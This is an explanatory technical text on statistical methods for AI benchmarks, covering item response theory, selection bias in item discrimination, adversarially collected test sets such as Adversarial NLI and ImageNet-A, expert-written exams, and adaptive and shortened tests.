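The highest discrimination estimates interest benchmark builders most, but they are also the least reliable. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on benchmarks that record whether a language model's response to a prompt is safe. They split their pool of up to 192 language models in half, fitted the two-parameter item response model to one half, and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination. They then re-estimated the discrimination of those prompts on the other half. The prompts kept 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set.

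An estimate is the true value plus an error, so picking the points with the highest estimates favours those with large positive errors. Suppose 500 points all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 25 highest estimates will average about 2.0. If the discrimination of those 25 points is estimated again from new models, the average will be about 1.0, because the new errors are independent of the old ones. The average estimate halves although the points haven't changed, and choosing them was no better than choosing at random.

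If the true values also vary, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the best 25 will average about 2.5 in the first estimates and 1.7 in the second, which is about 70% as high. This time they really are better than average, but the first estimates still exaggerate how much better.

Small pools make the exaggeration worse than these normal errors suggest. As the earlier four-classifier example showed, a point that happens to split the pool perfectly has an infinite maximum-likelihood estimate. Such points rank at the top of the list, and a few new models are enough to spoil the perfect split.

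Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem by adding priors that pull extreme values towards the middle. The 25 prompts then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. The priors make the estimates more trustworthy, but the share retained doesn't fully measure how good the selection is, because a prior strong enough to give every prompt the same discrimination would achieve 100% and make the selection worthless. It would help to know how often the two halves yielded the same prompts.

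The effect also applies to the lowest estimates. The most negative estimates will on average be less negative when the points are re-estimated, so an analyst who deletes every negative point will throw out some sound ones. Choosing points with one half of the model pool and reporting their discrimination from the other half removes the bias from the reported figure, but it leaves only half the models for each step, which is a real drawback when the pool is small.

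### The same questions in other languages

If discrimination is a property of the question, it should stay much the same when the question is translated. Dhar and colleagues tested this on the word problems and on Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU from which they used 400 questions in each of seven languages. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately for each language and, for Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas. All of the roughly 100 language models they tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

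Difficulty estimates carried over moderately well between languages. In the one-parameter model, the average Spearman correlation between two languages was 0.50 for the word problems and 0.52 for Global MMLU. Correlations were higher between related languages, at 0.72 for German and Russian on the word problems, compared with 0.19 for French and Telugu. Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty better than questions in the humanities, business and social sciences.

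The average correlation for discrimination was only about 0.10 on both benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which summarises agreement across all the languages at once. W is about 1/7, or 0.14, when the rankings in seven languages are unrelated. The lowest W for discrimination on Global MMLU in the two-parameter model was 0.13, so in at least one subject area the languages agreed no better than chance.

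Estimation error can explain some of the disagreement between languages, but not most of it. The correlation of 0.61 between half-pools implies, by the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of about 0.76 for the full pool. If each word problem had the same true discrimination in every language, the estimates from two languages should therefore correlate at around 0.76. Under the two-parameter model, they correlate at only 0.10.

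Changing the language changes more than the wording. A small model that can reason in English may barely understand Telugu, which changes the spread of ability in the pool and therefore which problems separate strong models from weak ones. The same model may also fail on different problems in each language. The result shows that discrimination estimated from English answers is close to useless for predicting which questions discriminate in another language, but it doesn't show that translators damaged the questions.

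Even difficulty estimates carry over only partly from one language to another. Dhar and colleagues used the questions with the most stable rankings to line up the scales, then looked for questions that had become easier or harder relative to English. On average, 48% of the remaining word problems and 32% of the remaining Global MMLU questions had shifted significantly. The share on Global MMLU ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. They suggest retranslating or removing the questions that shifted.

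### When a benchmark measures several skills

Every estimate so far is based on the assumption that classifiers differ along a single scale of ability. If a benchmark tests two skills, a good point can have a discrimination near zero.

Suppose a test has 90 algebra questions and 10 geometry questions, all with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, and that skill in algebra is unrelated to skill in geometry across the pool of classifiers. An algebra question then has an item-rest correlation of about 0.40. A geometry question has one of about 0.04, because the total score measures almost only algebra. Its correlation with the score on the other nine geometry questions is about 0.34. If the two skills instead have a correlation of −0.3, the geometry question's item-rest correlation falls to about −0.08. An analyst who removes points with low or negative correlations would delete the geometry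 questions first and then report that the benchmark had become more consistent.

OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated with ability on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. If a pooled safety score mostly rewarded refusals, many sound OR-Bench-Hard prompts would have negative discrimination. Across the eight benchmarks in the study, one factor explained 47% of the variance in ability and three factors explained 77%.

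MMLU-Pro is a less extreme case. The researchers behind OpenEval ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions on which models tend to succeed or fail together, and kept four factors. They gave the 100 questions most strongly tied to each factor to GPT-5, which proposed a description, and then revised the descriptions by hand:

- multi-step quantitative problems
- recall of specialist facts, with simple reasoning
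- explanation of concepts
- judgments about particular cases

The factors cut across school subjects, so two physics questions could belong to different ones. To check the groups, the researchers compared models' scores on each one with their scores on two outside benchmarks, GPQA and the competition problems of Omni-MATH. The first group was more closely related to formal reasoning than the second and third, as they had predicted. This makes the groups plausible, but the researchers call the descriptions exploratory, and a language model will usually find a theme in 100 questions if asked to.

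Questions sometimes group together because they share an answer rather than a skill. The same researchers analysed a set of short deduction puzzles from bAbI, in which the answer is always one of four animals. The questions fell into three clusters that matched the answers almost perfectly. One had only "sheep" questions, another had nearly all the "wolf" questions, and the third had the "mouse" questions and nearly all the "cat" questions. Some models apparently tended to answer with particular animals, so their results reflected this bias as well as their ability to deduce.

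### Preferences for particular answers

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied this problem on a much larger scale, with 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BBH. Their method extends the Rasch model by placing every model and every question on a two-dimensional map. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ + β − distance)

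where θ is the model's overall strength, β is the question's easiness, and the distance is the one between the model and the question on the map. Two models of equal strength can therefore have different chances on the same question, which neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model allows.

On the map, questions from one task often split according to their correct answer. The 250 questions of the Navigation task formed two separate groups, one for "Yes" and one for "No". This happens because some models give mostly one answer. In the raw answers for another task, Web of Lies, one model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, and a second model did the opposite. Both scored about 50%, while a third model did well on both kinds and scored 92%. In a pool with many models like the first two, the discrimination of a "Yes" question partly measures which models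 tend to answer "Yes".

Models with nearly equal totals can still differ in this way. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model got 3,253 and 3,239 questions right, and exactly one of them was right on 2,158. A single ability could produce this much disagreement, since two equally strong models that each have a 56% chance on every question would disagree on about 2,800. But it can't explain where they disagree. Phi was right on 92% of the questions about adjective order and DeepSeek on 56%, while on geometric shapes Phi got 22% and DeepSeek 56%. When discriminations are positive, the two-parameter model gives the stronger of two models a better chance on every question, so gaps this large in opposite directions are evidence against it.

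Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do well when a particular answer is correct, and ranked the models with and without it. Leaving it out moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median change among the 1,348 models was 61 places.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues scored the same questions in two ways, by the probability a model gave to an option's letter and by the probability it gave to the option's full text. Without adjustment, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. After they removed the estimated preferences for particular letters, the correlation fell to 0.88. A model that does well on questions whose answer is "A" may favor that letter, or it may be better at those particular questions, and the extra term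 captures both effects.

The evidence for adding more dimensions is also mixed. In a pool of 100 models, the two-dimensional map improved predictions of held-back answers in all ten trials, even after the fit had allowed for each model's results on every combination of task and answer. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from 70% to 72%. Hofmann and colleagues, however, got better results with a single ability per benchmark. BBH combines two dozen different tasks, so it probably tests several skills, while a benchmark with one kind of question may need only one dimension.

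## Collecting and writing harder test points

Benchmark builders have tried to make tests harder by collecting examples that current models get wrong, deleting examples that a model can predict easily, adding wrong answer options to existing questions, and hiring specialists to write new questions. Each method relies on a person or model to judge which points are hard enough, and the choice of judge can change the ranking of classifiers as well as their scores.

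### Questions that fool a language model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is about natural language inference, a three-class task in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Good models already scored around 90% on the standard test sets, SNLI and MNLI.

Nie and colleagues gave crowd workers a passage and a target label, and asked them to write a statement that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each statement the model misclassified, and a third broke ties. Only statements that passed this check could enter the test set.

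The model under attack, usually called the adversary, was BERT in round 1 and a set of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. BERT and RoBERTa are both pretrained language models, and RoBERTa is the stronger. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% in round 1 to about 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3. The table gives the first scores. "All data" means SNLI, MNLI, a third dataset and the training examples from all three rounds:

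| Model | Training data | SNLI | MNLI | Round 1 (adversary BERT) | Round 2 (adversary RoBERTa) | Round 3 (adversary RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 91.3% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 92.6% | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | All data | 90.4% | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | All data | 91.8% | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
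| RoBERTa | All data | 92.6% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The new test points were clearly harder for every model, including XLNet, which had not been an adversary. But the ranking of models depends on which model was the adversary. With SNLI and MNLI as training data, RoBERTa beats BERT on both ordinary test sets. In round 1 RoBERTa leads by 47.6 percentage points, because BERT's score is zero by construction. In rounds 2 and 3 BERT leads by 3.5 and 6.7 percentage points. Round 3 has 1,200 test points, so BERT's lead there is nearly four standard errors by the unpaired calculation.

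The same pattern appears with all the training data. RoBERTa beats XLNet in round 1 but trails it in rounds 2 and 3, although each of those two gaps is less than two standard errors.

Later models overcame much of the difficulty. In 2023 Google's PaLM 2 scored 73.1%, 63.4% and 67.1% on the three rounds.

### Photographs that fool an image classifier

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine. They deleted every image that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly or for which it gave the true class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, these steps cut 81,413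 images to 8,925, then 1,452, then 80. The whole set has 7,500 images.

Ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on the usual ImageNet images from these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, the deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a transformer, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, so most of the images have a recognisable answer.

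Newer models soon did well on the test. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web, scored 77.1%. Google's CoCa reached 90.2% in 2022, matching the estimate of human accuracy.

CLIP's result also shows that such gaps are hard to interpret. CLIP and ResNet-101 both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP scored 74 points higher. Some of that difference is real, because CLIP also led by about 40 points on ObjectNet, a set of household photographs chosen without using a model. But ImageNet-A excludes every image that a close relative of ResNet-101 could classify, and nobody removed the images that CLIP could classify.

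### Deleting the points that a model can predict

Builders can also make a test harder by throwing points away. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied AFLite, an algorithm that first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019). It is meant to remove points that a classifier can solve from superficial cues, such as a choice of words that gives the label away. It works as follows:

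1. Train a strong model on a small sample of the data and set the sample aside.
2. Use that model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers, called its representation.
3. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other.
4. For each example, compute the share of these predictions that are right.
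5. Delete the examples with the highest shares, provided they exceed a threshold, and return to step 3 until too few examples qualify.

The share in step 4 is a proportion correct, but the classifier pool is unusual because all its members are weak and use the same model's representation.

On SNLI, filtering with RoBERTa's representation lowered a RoBERTa model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while human performance remained high. The filter kept about a third of the 550,000 training examples.

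### The objection that chosen points are unfair

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing points this way can reward a model for being different from the adversary rather than better. A model can do well by making fewer errors than the adversary. It can also do well just by making different errors, because the points that would expose them are no longer in the test.

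Suppose the adversary gets 900 of 1,000 candidate points right, and the builder keeps the other 100. Model X fails on 80 of those 100 and on nothing else, so its accuracy on all candidates is 92%. Model Y fails on only 50 of the 100, but also on 150 points that the adversary got right, so its accuracy is 80%. On the benchmark, X scores 20% and Y scores 50%.

Bowman and Dahl also object that the filter removes from the test set whole skills that the adversary has mastered but the task still requires. They prefer larger and more reliable test sets drawn in the ordinary way. They concede that this is expensive when models are already good, and estimate that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many points as detecting one from 80% to 81%. By the usual unpaired formula the factor is only about twelve, since the variance of a score also shrinks as accuracy approaches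 100%, but that is still many more points to check carefully.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection most thoroughly, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation points and ran it with each of 18 models as the adversary on four datasets: SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning. They then trained the same 18 models fully and scored each on every filtered set.

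Filtering with stronger adversaries left points that were harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, and none rose.

A fall of several places may reflect a small loss of accuracy, because the models' scores were close. On the full MNLI set, DeBERTa-Large ranked second of the 18 with 90.5%. If it alone lost one percentage point, it would drop to sixth. But noise should push some models up and others down, so the fact that none of the adversary's relatives rose is good evidence of a bias against them.

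The rankings were also unstable when the adversary was unrelated to the model under test, but here noise is a more likely explanation. On SNLI and MNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% against the strongest adversaries, not far above chance, so a few answers could change a model's rank. On the commonsense tests, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. Filtering that is too severe can therefore make a comparison unreliable even if it treats every model alike.

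### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

Phang and colleagues also found that, whichever model served as adversary, the SNLI and MNLI validation points that survived filtering were those whose five labellers agreed least. Agreement was lower when the adversary was stronger. Some of these points may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

Keeping only the points an adversary fails on raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are mislabelled, and the adversary is right on 90% of the correctly labelled points and matches 10% of the wrong labels. It then fails on 95 correctly labelled points and 45 mislabelled ones, so keeping only its failures raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%. If the adversary is right on 98% of the correctly labelled points and matches 2% of the wrong labels, the share rises to 72%.

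Human checks remove some wrong labels, but reviewers must catch a larger share of them as models improve to keep the test equally accurate. If reviewers catch nine in ten wrong labels, about 5% of labels are still wrong in the test built with the first adversary and about 20% in the test built with the second. The two extra checks in Adversarial NLI are therefore essential to its procedure.

### Several adversaries and repeated rounds

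Dynabench is a web platform where people write examples against live models in successive rounds. It started with four tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) accept that a test may depend too heavily on the model it was written against, and propose using several models with different architectures. They did this in a fourth round of language inference, with two architectures as adversaries. Rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI had also used several models, but all were RoBERTa models, and the table shows that this did not protect RoBERTa.

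A mixed pool of adversary models spreads the disadvantage among them, but each is still at a disadvantage against a model outside the pool. Kiela and colleagues admit that they cannot account for future models. Phang and colleagues add that using several adversaries would take more resources and would not resolve disputed labels. They advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the adversary itself, since this overstates how hard the test is for other models.

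Kiela and colleagues also suggest scoring each model on every round and on ordinary test sets. *Dynaboard* (2021), the platform's scoring system, did this for language inference by combining SNLI, MNLI and the first three adversarial rounds. Whoever runs the task sets the weights, which can change which model ranks first. With equal weights on the five scores in the table, RoBERTa averages 70.1% and XLNet 69.6%. On rounds 2 and 3 alone, XLNet leads 49.5% to 46.7%. *Dynatask* (2022) later opened the platform to other tasks.

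Repeated rounds might also restore the variety that a single adversary removes. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) by collecting 20 rounds of language inference examples about ten passages. One group of workers wrote against a model that the researchers updated after every round, another against a fixed model, and a third with no model. The group with no model produced the best training data for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on examples written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on examples written with no model.

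This result supports using adversarial rounds to collect training data. It provides little evidence about whether an adversarial test ranks models fairly, because Wallace and colleagues tested their models on about 1,000 questions that experts had written with no model in the loop.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, found limits to what rounds of data collection can guarantee. In their idealised process, annotators find all of a model's errors and mix them into the next round's data. If developers could fit each round's data perfectly, no two of the models would share an error, so a majority vote of three would always be right. If each model has an error rate of up to ε on its own data, the vote's error is of the order of ε² when the starting data resemble the target. For ε = 5%, that is about 0.25%, ignoring a constant factor.

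Further rounds aren't guaranteed to help, because later models may forget what earlier ones had learned. These are worst-case results, so they don't contradict the steady gains that Wallace and colleagues saw. Shirali and colleagues also proved that when some labels are wrong, the rounds concentrate on the mislabelled points, as the arithmetic of filtering would suggest.

### More options in MMLU-Pro

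Yubo Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro from MMLU in 2024. They ran eight small models from four families on MMLU's questions and deleted each question that more than four models answered correctly. They added new questions from other sources, mostly in science and mathematics, and used GPT-4-Turbo to raise the number of options from four to as many as ten. Experts then checked the answers and removed added options that were meant to be wrong but were also correct.

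A majority vote among eight weak models is a gentler filter than one strong adversary. It removes questions that most of the models answer correctly, and no particular model has to fail a question for it to be kept.

GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, about 9 points ahead of GPT-4-Turbo, although the two had been within about 2 points of each other on MMLU. If the two models' scores are treated as independent, a 2-point gap near 88% on MMLU's 14,042 questions is about 5 standard errors. The gap on MMLU-Pro is about 15 standard errors, so the harder test separated these two models better.

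The lower chance of guessing correctly explains only a little of this. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, going from four options to ten multiplies the gap between two models by 0.9/0.75, so a 2-point gap becomes 2.4 points. The rest must come from the choice of questions and from wrong options that a model with partial knowledge is likely to pick. Ten options do make each answer more informative. Lowering the guessing rate from 0.25 to 0.10 raises a test point's information by about a third for a model whose ability equals the point's difficulty, from 0.15 to 0.20 when a = 1.

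The advantage has since shrunk. The best models scored around 90% by the end of 2025, and the audit with the OpenEval archive had already found that many questions were easy for models released after mid-2024.

### Questions by specialists

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were working towards doctorates. Two other experts in the field tried each question, and its writer could revise it after the first expert commented. Three highly educated people from other fields then tried it with web access, usually spending more than half an hour on it. Experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. GPT-4 scored 39%.

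GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and at most one of the three outsiders did. This selects for questions that discriminate between experts and outsiders. Because the selection relied on people, no model was at a disadvantage by design. But with only five people per question, some easier questions get through. A question that each outsider has a 50% chance of answering correctly still meets the outsider criterion half the time.

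In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, which means it got about eleven questions wrong. A model scoring 92% would miss only four or five more. In under three years, GPQA Diamond went from distinguishing experts from laypeople to barely distinguishing the best models from one another.

Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. The organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be correct, since it might have guessed. The final set has 2,500 questions, but only about a quarter are multiple-choice, so most of the exam is not classification in the sense used here.

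The first models tested on the exam scored below 10%, partly because some of them had been used to filter the questions. By February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 44.4% without tools, and stronger models have appeared since.

The exam also has many doubtful answers. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers did their own review and estimated expert disagreement at about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% overall. The two groups used different standards, but even the lowest figure is high for questions that specialists wrote and reviewed. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a model that is always right would score about 85%, and a model that scores higher must be giving some of the same wrong answers.

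### Filling gaps in difficulty

Adversarial collection and expert writing both aim for harder points in general. BenchFill, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2026, aims for a particular difficulty. It builds on their theorem that a gain confined to an empty interval of difficulty can go undetected. The procedure has these steps:

1. Find the largest empty interval between two neighbouring test points and take its midpoint as the target.
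2. Choose the four existing questions whose difficulty is closest to the target.
3. Ask a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, for four rewrites of each question. The prompt includes the target and up to 16 nearby questions with their difficulties.
4. Have a second model, GPT-5.4, check that each rewrite has a correct answer.
5. Give the valid rewrites to the models that set the original difficulty scale. Hold the models' abilities fixed and estimate only the difficulty of each new question.
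6. Add the results to the list of possible starting questions and repeat, for up to eight rounds, until a rewrite lands within 0.01 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1.
7. Keep the closest rewrite and have at least three people check it.

In one example, BenchFill started with a problem about six black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard, which had a difficulty of 0.864. The target difficulty was 0.885, and BenchFill produced a problem about seven black rooks on a 9 × 9 board with an estimated difficulty of 0.886.

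Sun and colleagues added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, which cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%, and by 33% on average. Perfect placement would have cut it by only 35%, because when a new point divides one of the largest gaps, the next-largest gap takes its place. A simpler method with the same number of rewrites, but without the feedback in step 6, cut it by 18%. All 24 new questions passed the human check.

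The rewrites are probably placed less precisely than their reported average distance from the target, 0.005, suggests. Twelve models with 32 attempts each give at most 384 answers per rewrite. If the average information per answer is 0.12, the standard error of the difficulty is about 0.15, or 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale if the original difficulties span six units. Choosing the closest of many rewrites favours those whose estimation errors happen to bring them nearer the target, much as choosing the most discriminating points favours those whose discrimination is overestimated.

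A smaller gap is also the quantity that the method sets out to reduce, so it doesn't show that the benchmark has become more useful. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether one added question could reveal a model's progress. They took three models and three sets of 30 competition problems (AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026), trained each model further so that it would improve near one gap, and ran every question 32 times before and after:

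| Problems | Gain on the original 30 | Gain with the BenchFill question | p-value with the question | Rise on the added question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.10 points | 2.42 points | 0.006 | 23 of 32 runs |
| AIME 2025 | 1.04 points | 3.73 points | 0.0005 | 27 of 32 runs |
| AIME 2026 | 0.21 points | 3.43 points | 0.00001 | 32 of 32 runs |

None of the gains on the original problems was significant. The last column, which follows from the two columns of gains, shows that nearly all of the improvement came from the added question. On AIME 2026 the model went from never solving that question to always solving it, while its average on the other 30 barely changed. Training on problems very similar to the added question could produce this pattern, whereas a general gain in ability would also raise the success rate on neighbouring problems. The experiment confirms that a new point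 can detect a gain at exactly its own position, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such narrow gains.

The experiment also compares a model only with an earlier version of itself. Three new test points make little difference when comparing two different models on a large benchmark. On the 717 questions of MMLU-Pro Biology, they can change a model's score by at most 0.4 percentage points. The effect could be larger on a set of 30 problems. Sun and colleagues also released expanded versions of AIME, with 50 to 53 questions, and of AMC 2023, another mathematics contest, with 80 questions instead of 40.

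Adding questions of any difficulty should make the scores less noisy. But rewrites may add less than their number suggests, because a model that solves the six-rook problem is likely to solve the seven-rook one too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also warns that test questions written by language models are cheaper but may be less valid. To check whether the expanded sets rank models better, researchers could compare their rankings with those from other mathematics benchmarks. Sun and colleagues ran that check on the benchmarks they had pruned, but not on those they had expanded.

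## Selecting, reordering and rescoring existing test points

A benchmark that barely separates the best models may still contain a few hundred test points that separate them well. Evaluators can therefore keep the existing points and change which ones they test a model on, or how much each one counts. Most of these methods need a response matrix from earlier models.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question according to the answers so far. Song and Flach proposed this for machine learning benchmarks in 2021, and Hofmann and colleagues tried it on language models at a much larger scale, under the name Fluid Benchmarking. It works as follows:

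1. Fit the two-parameter model to the answers of earlier models, and from then on treat each point's difficulty and discrimination as known.
2. Give the new model the point with the most information at a starting ability.
3. Estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far.
4. Give it the remaining point with the most information at that estimate, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

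Suppose every point has a discrimination of 1, and the evaluator starts from a normal prior for ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first point has a difficulty of 0. A correct answer raises the ability estimate to 0.40, so the evaluator next picks the point with the closest difficulty, say 0.5. The estimate then rises to 0.76 if the model gets this point right and falls to 0.08 if it doesn't.

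Adaptive testing moves every model towards points that it gets right about half the time, so accuracy is nearly meaningless and the evaluator has to report the estimated ability instead.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the parameters from 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. They then tested six other models on the leaderboard's six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each. The table below gives two of the three measures they report. Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same ability. Fluctuation is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training, divided by its net change, so a score that rises steadily has a fluctuation of about 1. Lower is better for both:

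| Method | Rank distance, 10 points | 50 points | 500 points | Fluctuation, 10 points | 50 points | 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random points, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive points, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen points did slightly better on rank distance than 500 random ones. The middle row shows that replacing accuracy with ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing the points adaptively accounts for most of the drop in fluctuation. The figures are somewhat noisy, since the rank distance for random points scored by accuracy rose to 16.9 at 100 points.

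Adaptive selection also avoids many bad questions because it favours questions with high discrimination. On MMLU, adaptively selected 100-question tests contained an average of 0.01 questions with known label errors, compared with 0.75 for random tests. Evaluators can also stop testing when the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, that took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

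Adaptive tests suit training runs well, because a model passes through a wide range of abilities during training and no fixed set of points fits all of them. On the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, the gains were smaller and faded sooner. They chose the points using 75% of their models, tested the other 25%, and measured how closely each short test predicted the full score. With about ten points, adaptive tests had 18–34% less error than random ones on three benchmarks, and with 25 points they had 4–21% less. With 50 points, random tests did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

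The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Hofmann and colleagues did not measure how well an adaptive test recovers accuracy on the full benchmark, and a test that concentrates on points near a model's ability isn't designed to do that.

### Fixed short tests

Fixed short tests, in which every model answers the same few points, usually aim to recover the score on the full benchmark. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) report in *tinyBenchmarks* that running the full HELM suite can cost more than $10,000 per model. They cut each benchmark to 100 points by clustering the points on either their columns of the response matrix or their estimated item response parameters. They keep the point nearest the centre of each cluster and weight it by the cluster's share of the benchmark.

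Suppose the groups contain 600, 300 and 100 points, and a new model gets the first two representatives right and the third wrong. Weighting each representative by its group's share of the original points gives an estimated score of 0.6 + 0.3 = 90%, although the model got only two of three questions right.

Maia Polo and colleagues also use the item response model to predict whether the new model would have answered the skipped points correctly. The estimated score is the number of correct answers observed plus the sum of the predicted chances of a correct answer on the skipped points, divided by the size of the benchmark. With 100 answers to MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, more than 99% of the results are predicted, so the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on the item response model.

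Their best method predicted full MMLU accuracy to within 1.9 percentage points on average, for models released between 30 December and 18 January. For a model with 70% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and it would take about 370 to reach 1.9. The method needs fewer questions than random sampling, but it's too imprecise to rank two models that are one point apart.

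Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *metabench*, used the answers of more than 5,000 models to find the most informative of 28,632 points in the six benchmarks that Hofmann and colleagues later used. Their short versions average 143 points per benchmark and together keep about 3% of the original points. Hofmann and colleagues found that metabench nearly matched an adaptive test of the same length on rank distance (8.7 against 8.6), but its fluctuation was higher (17.9 against 5.5). The fluctuation of tinyBenchmarks was 30.5, worse than the 19.8 of 100 random points. One likely reason is that a single answer can stand for a large group of points, so changing that answer moves the score a lot.

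A new benchmark has no history of thousands of models. Zhang and colleagues designed their method, RepCore, for cases with only ten source models. It draws on each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers inside a model as it works, because ten right-or-wrong answers make many different points look identical. A small network converts the states of all ten models into a common 32-number description of each point, and the method then clusters these descriptions. This requires access to the models' internals, which companies rarely give for their closed models. With 50 points, the results were:

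| Method | BBH, rank correlation | BBH, error | GSM8K, rank correlation | GSM8K, error | SEED-Bench-2-Plus, rank correlation | SEED-Bench-2-Plus, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.905 | 5.4 | 0.917 | 3.7 | 0.861 | 5.3 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.901 | 4.5 | 0.896 | 3.4 | 0.863 | 3.8 |
| RepCore | 0.913 | 4.5 | 0.938 | 3.2 | 0.874 | 4.0 |

Errors are in percentage points, and SEED-Bench-2-Plus is a set of questions about images. RepCore ranks models best on all three benchmarks, but random points do nearly as well, and on two of the three they rank models slightly better than tinyBenchmarks does. Each ranking covers at least 80 models, so the top five can still be well out of order when the correlation is 0.9.

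### Recovering a score and separating the leaders

A short test that perfectly reproduces the full benchmark's scores also has the same faults. If the full benchmark barely separates the two best models, the short one will too. Which points an evaluator should keep depends on the goal.

Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy points and 100 hard ones, and each model gets either all or none of the points of each kind right. The evaluator can run only one point. An easy point is better for estimating an unknown model's full score, because it shows whether the score is at least 90% or at most 10%. A hard point would determine only 10 percentage points of the score. But if two models are both known to solve the easy points, only a hard point can show which is better.

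Real points are less clear-cut, but the contrast is still large. If two points both have a discrimination of 2 and their difficulties are −1 and 3, testing a model of ability 2.5 on the harder point gives about 200 times as much information as testing it on the easier one.

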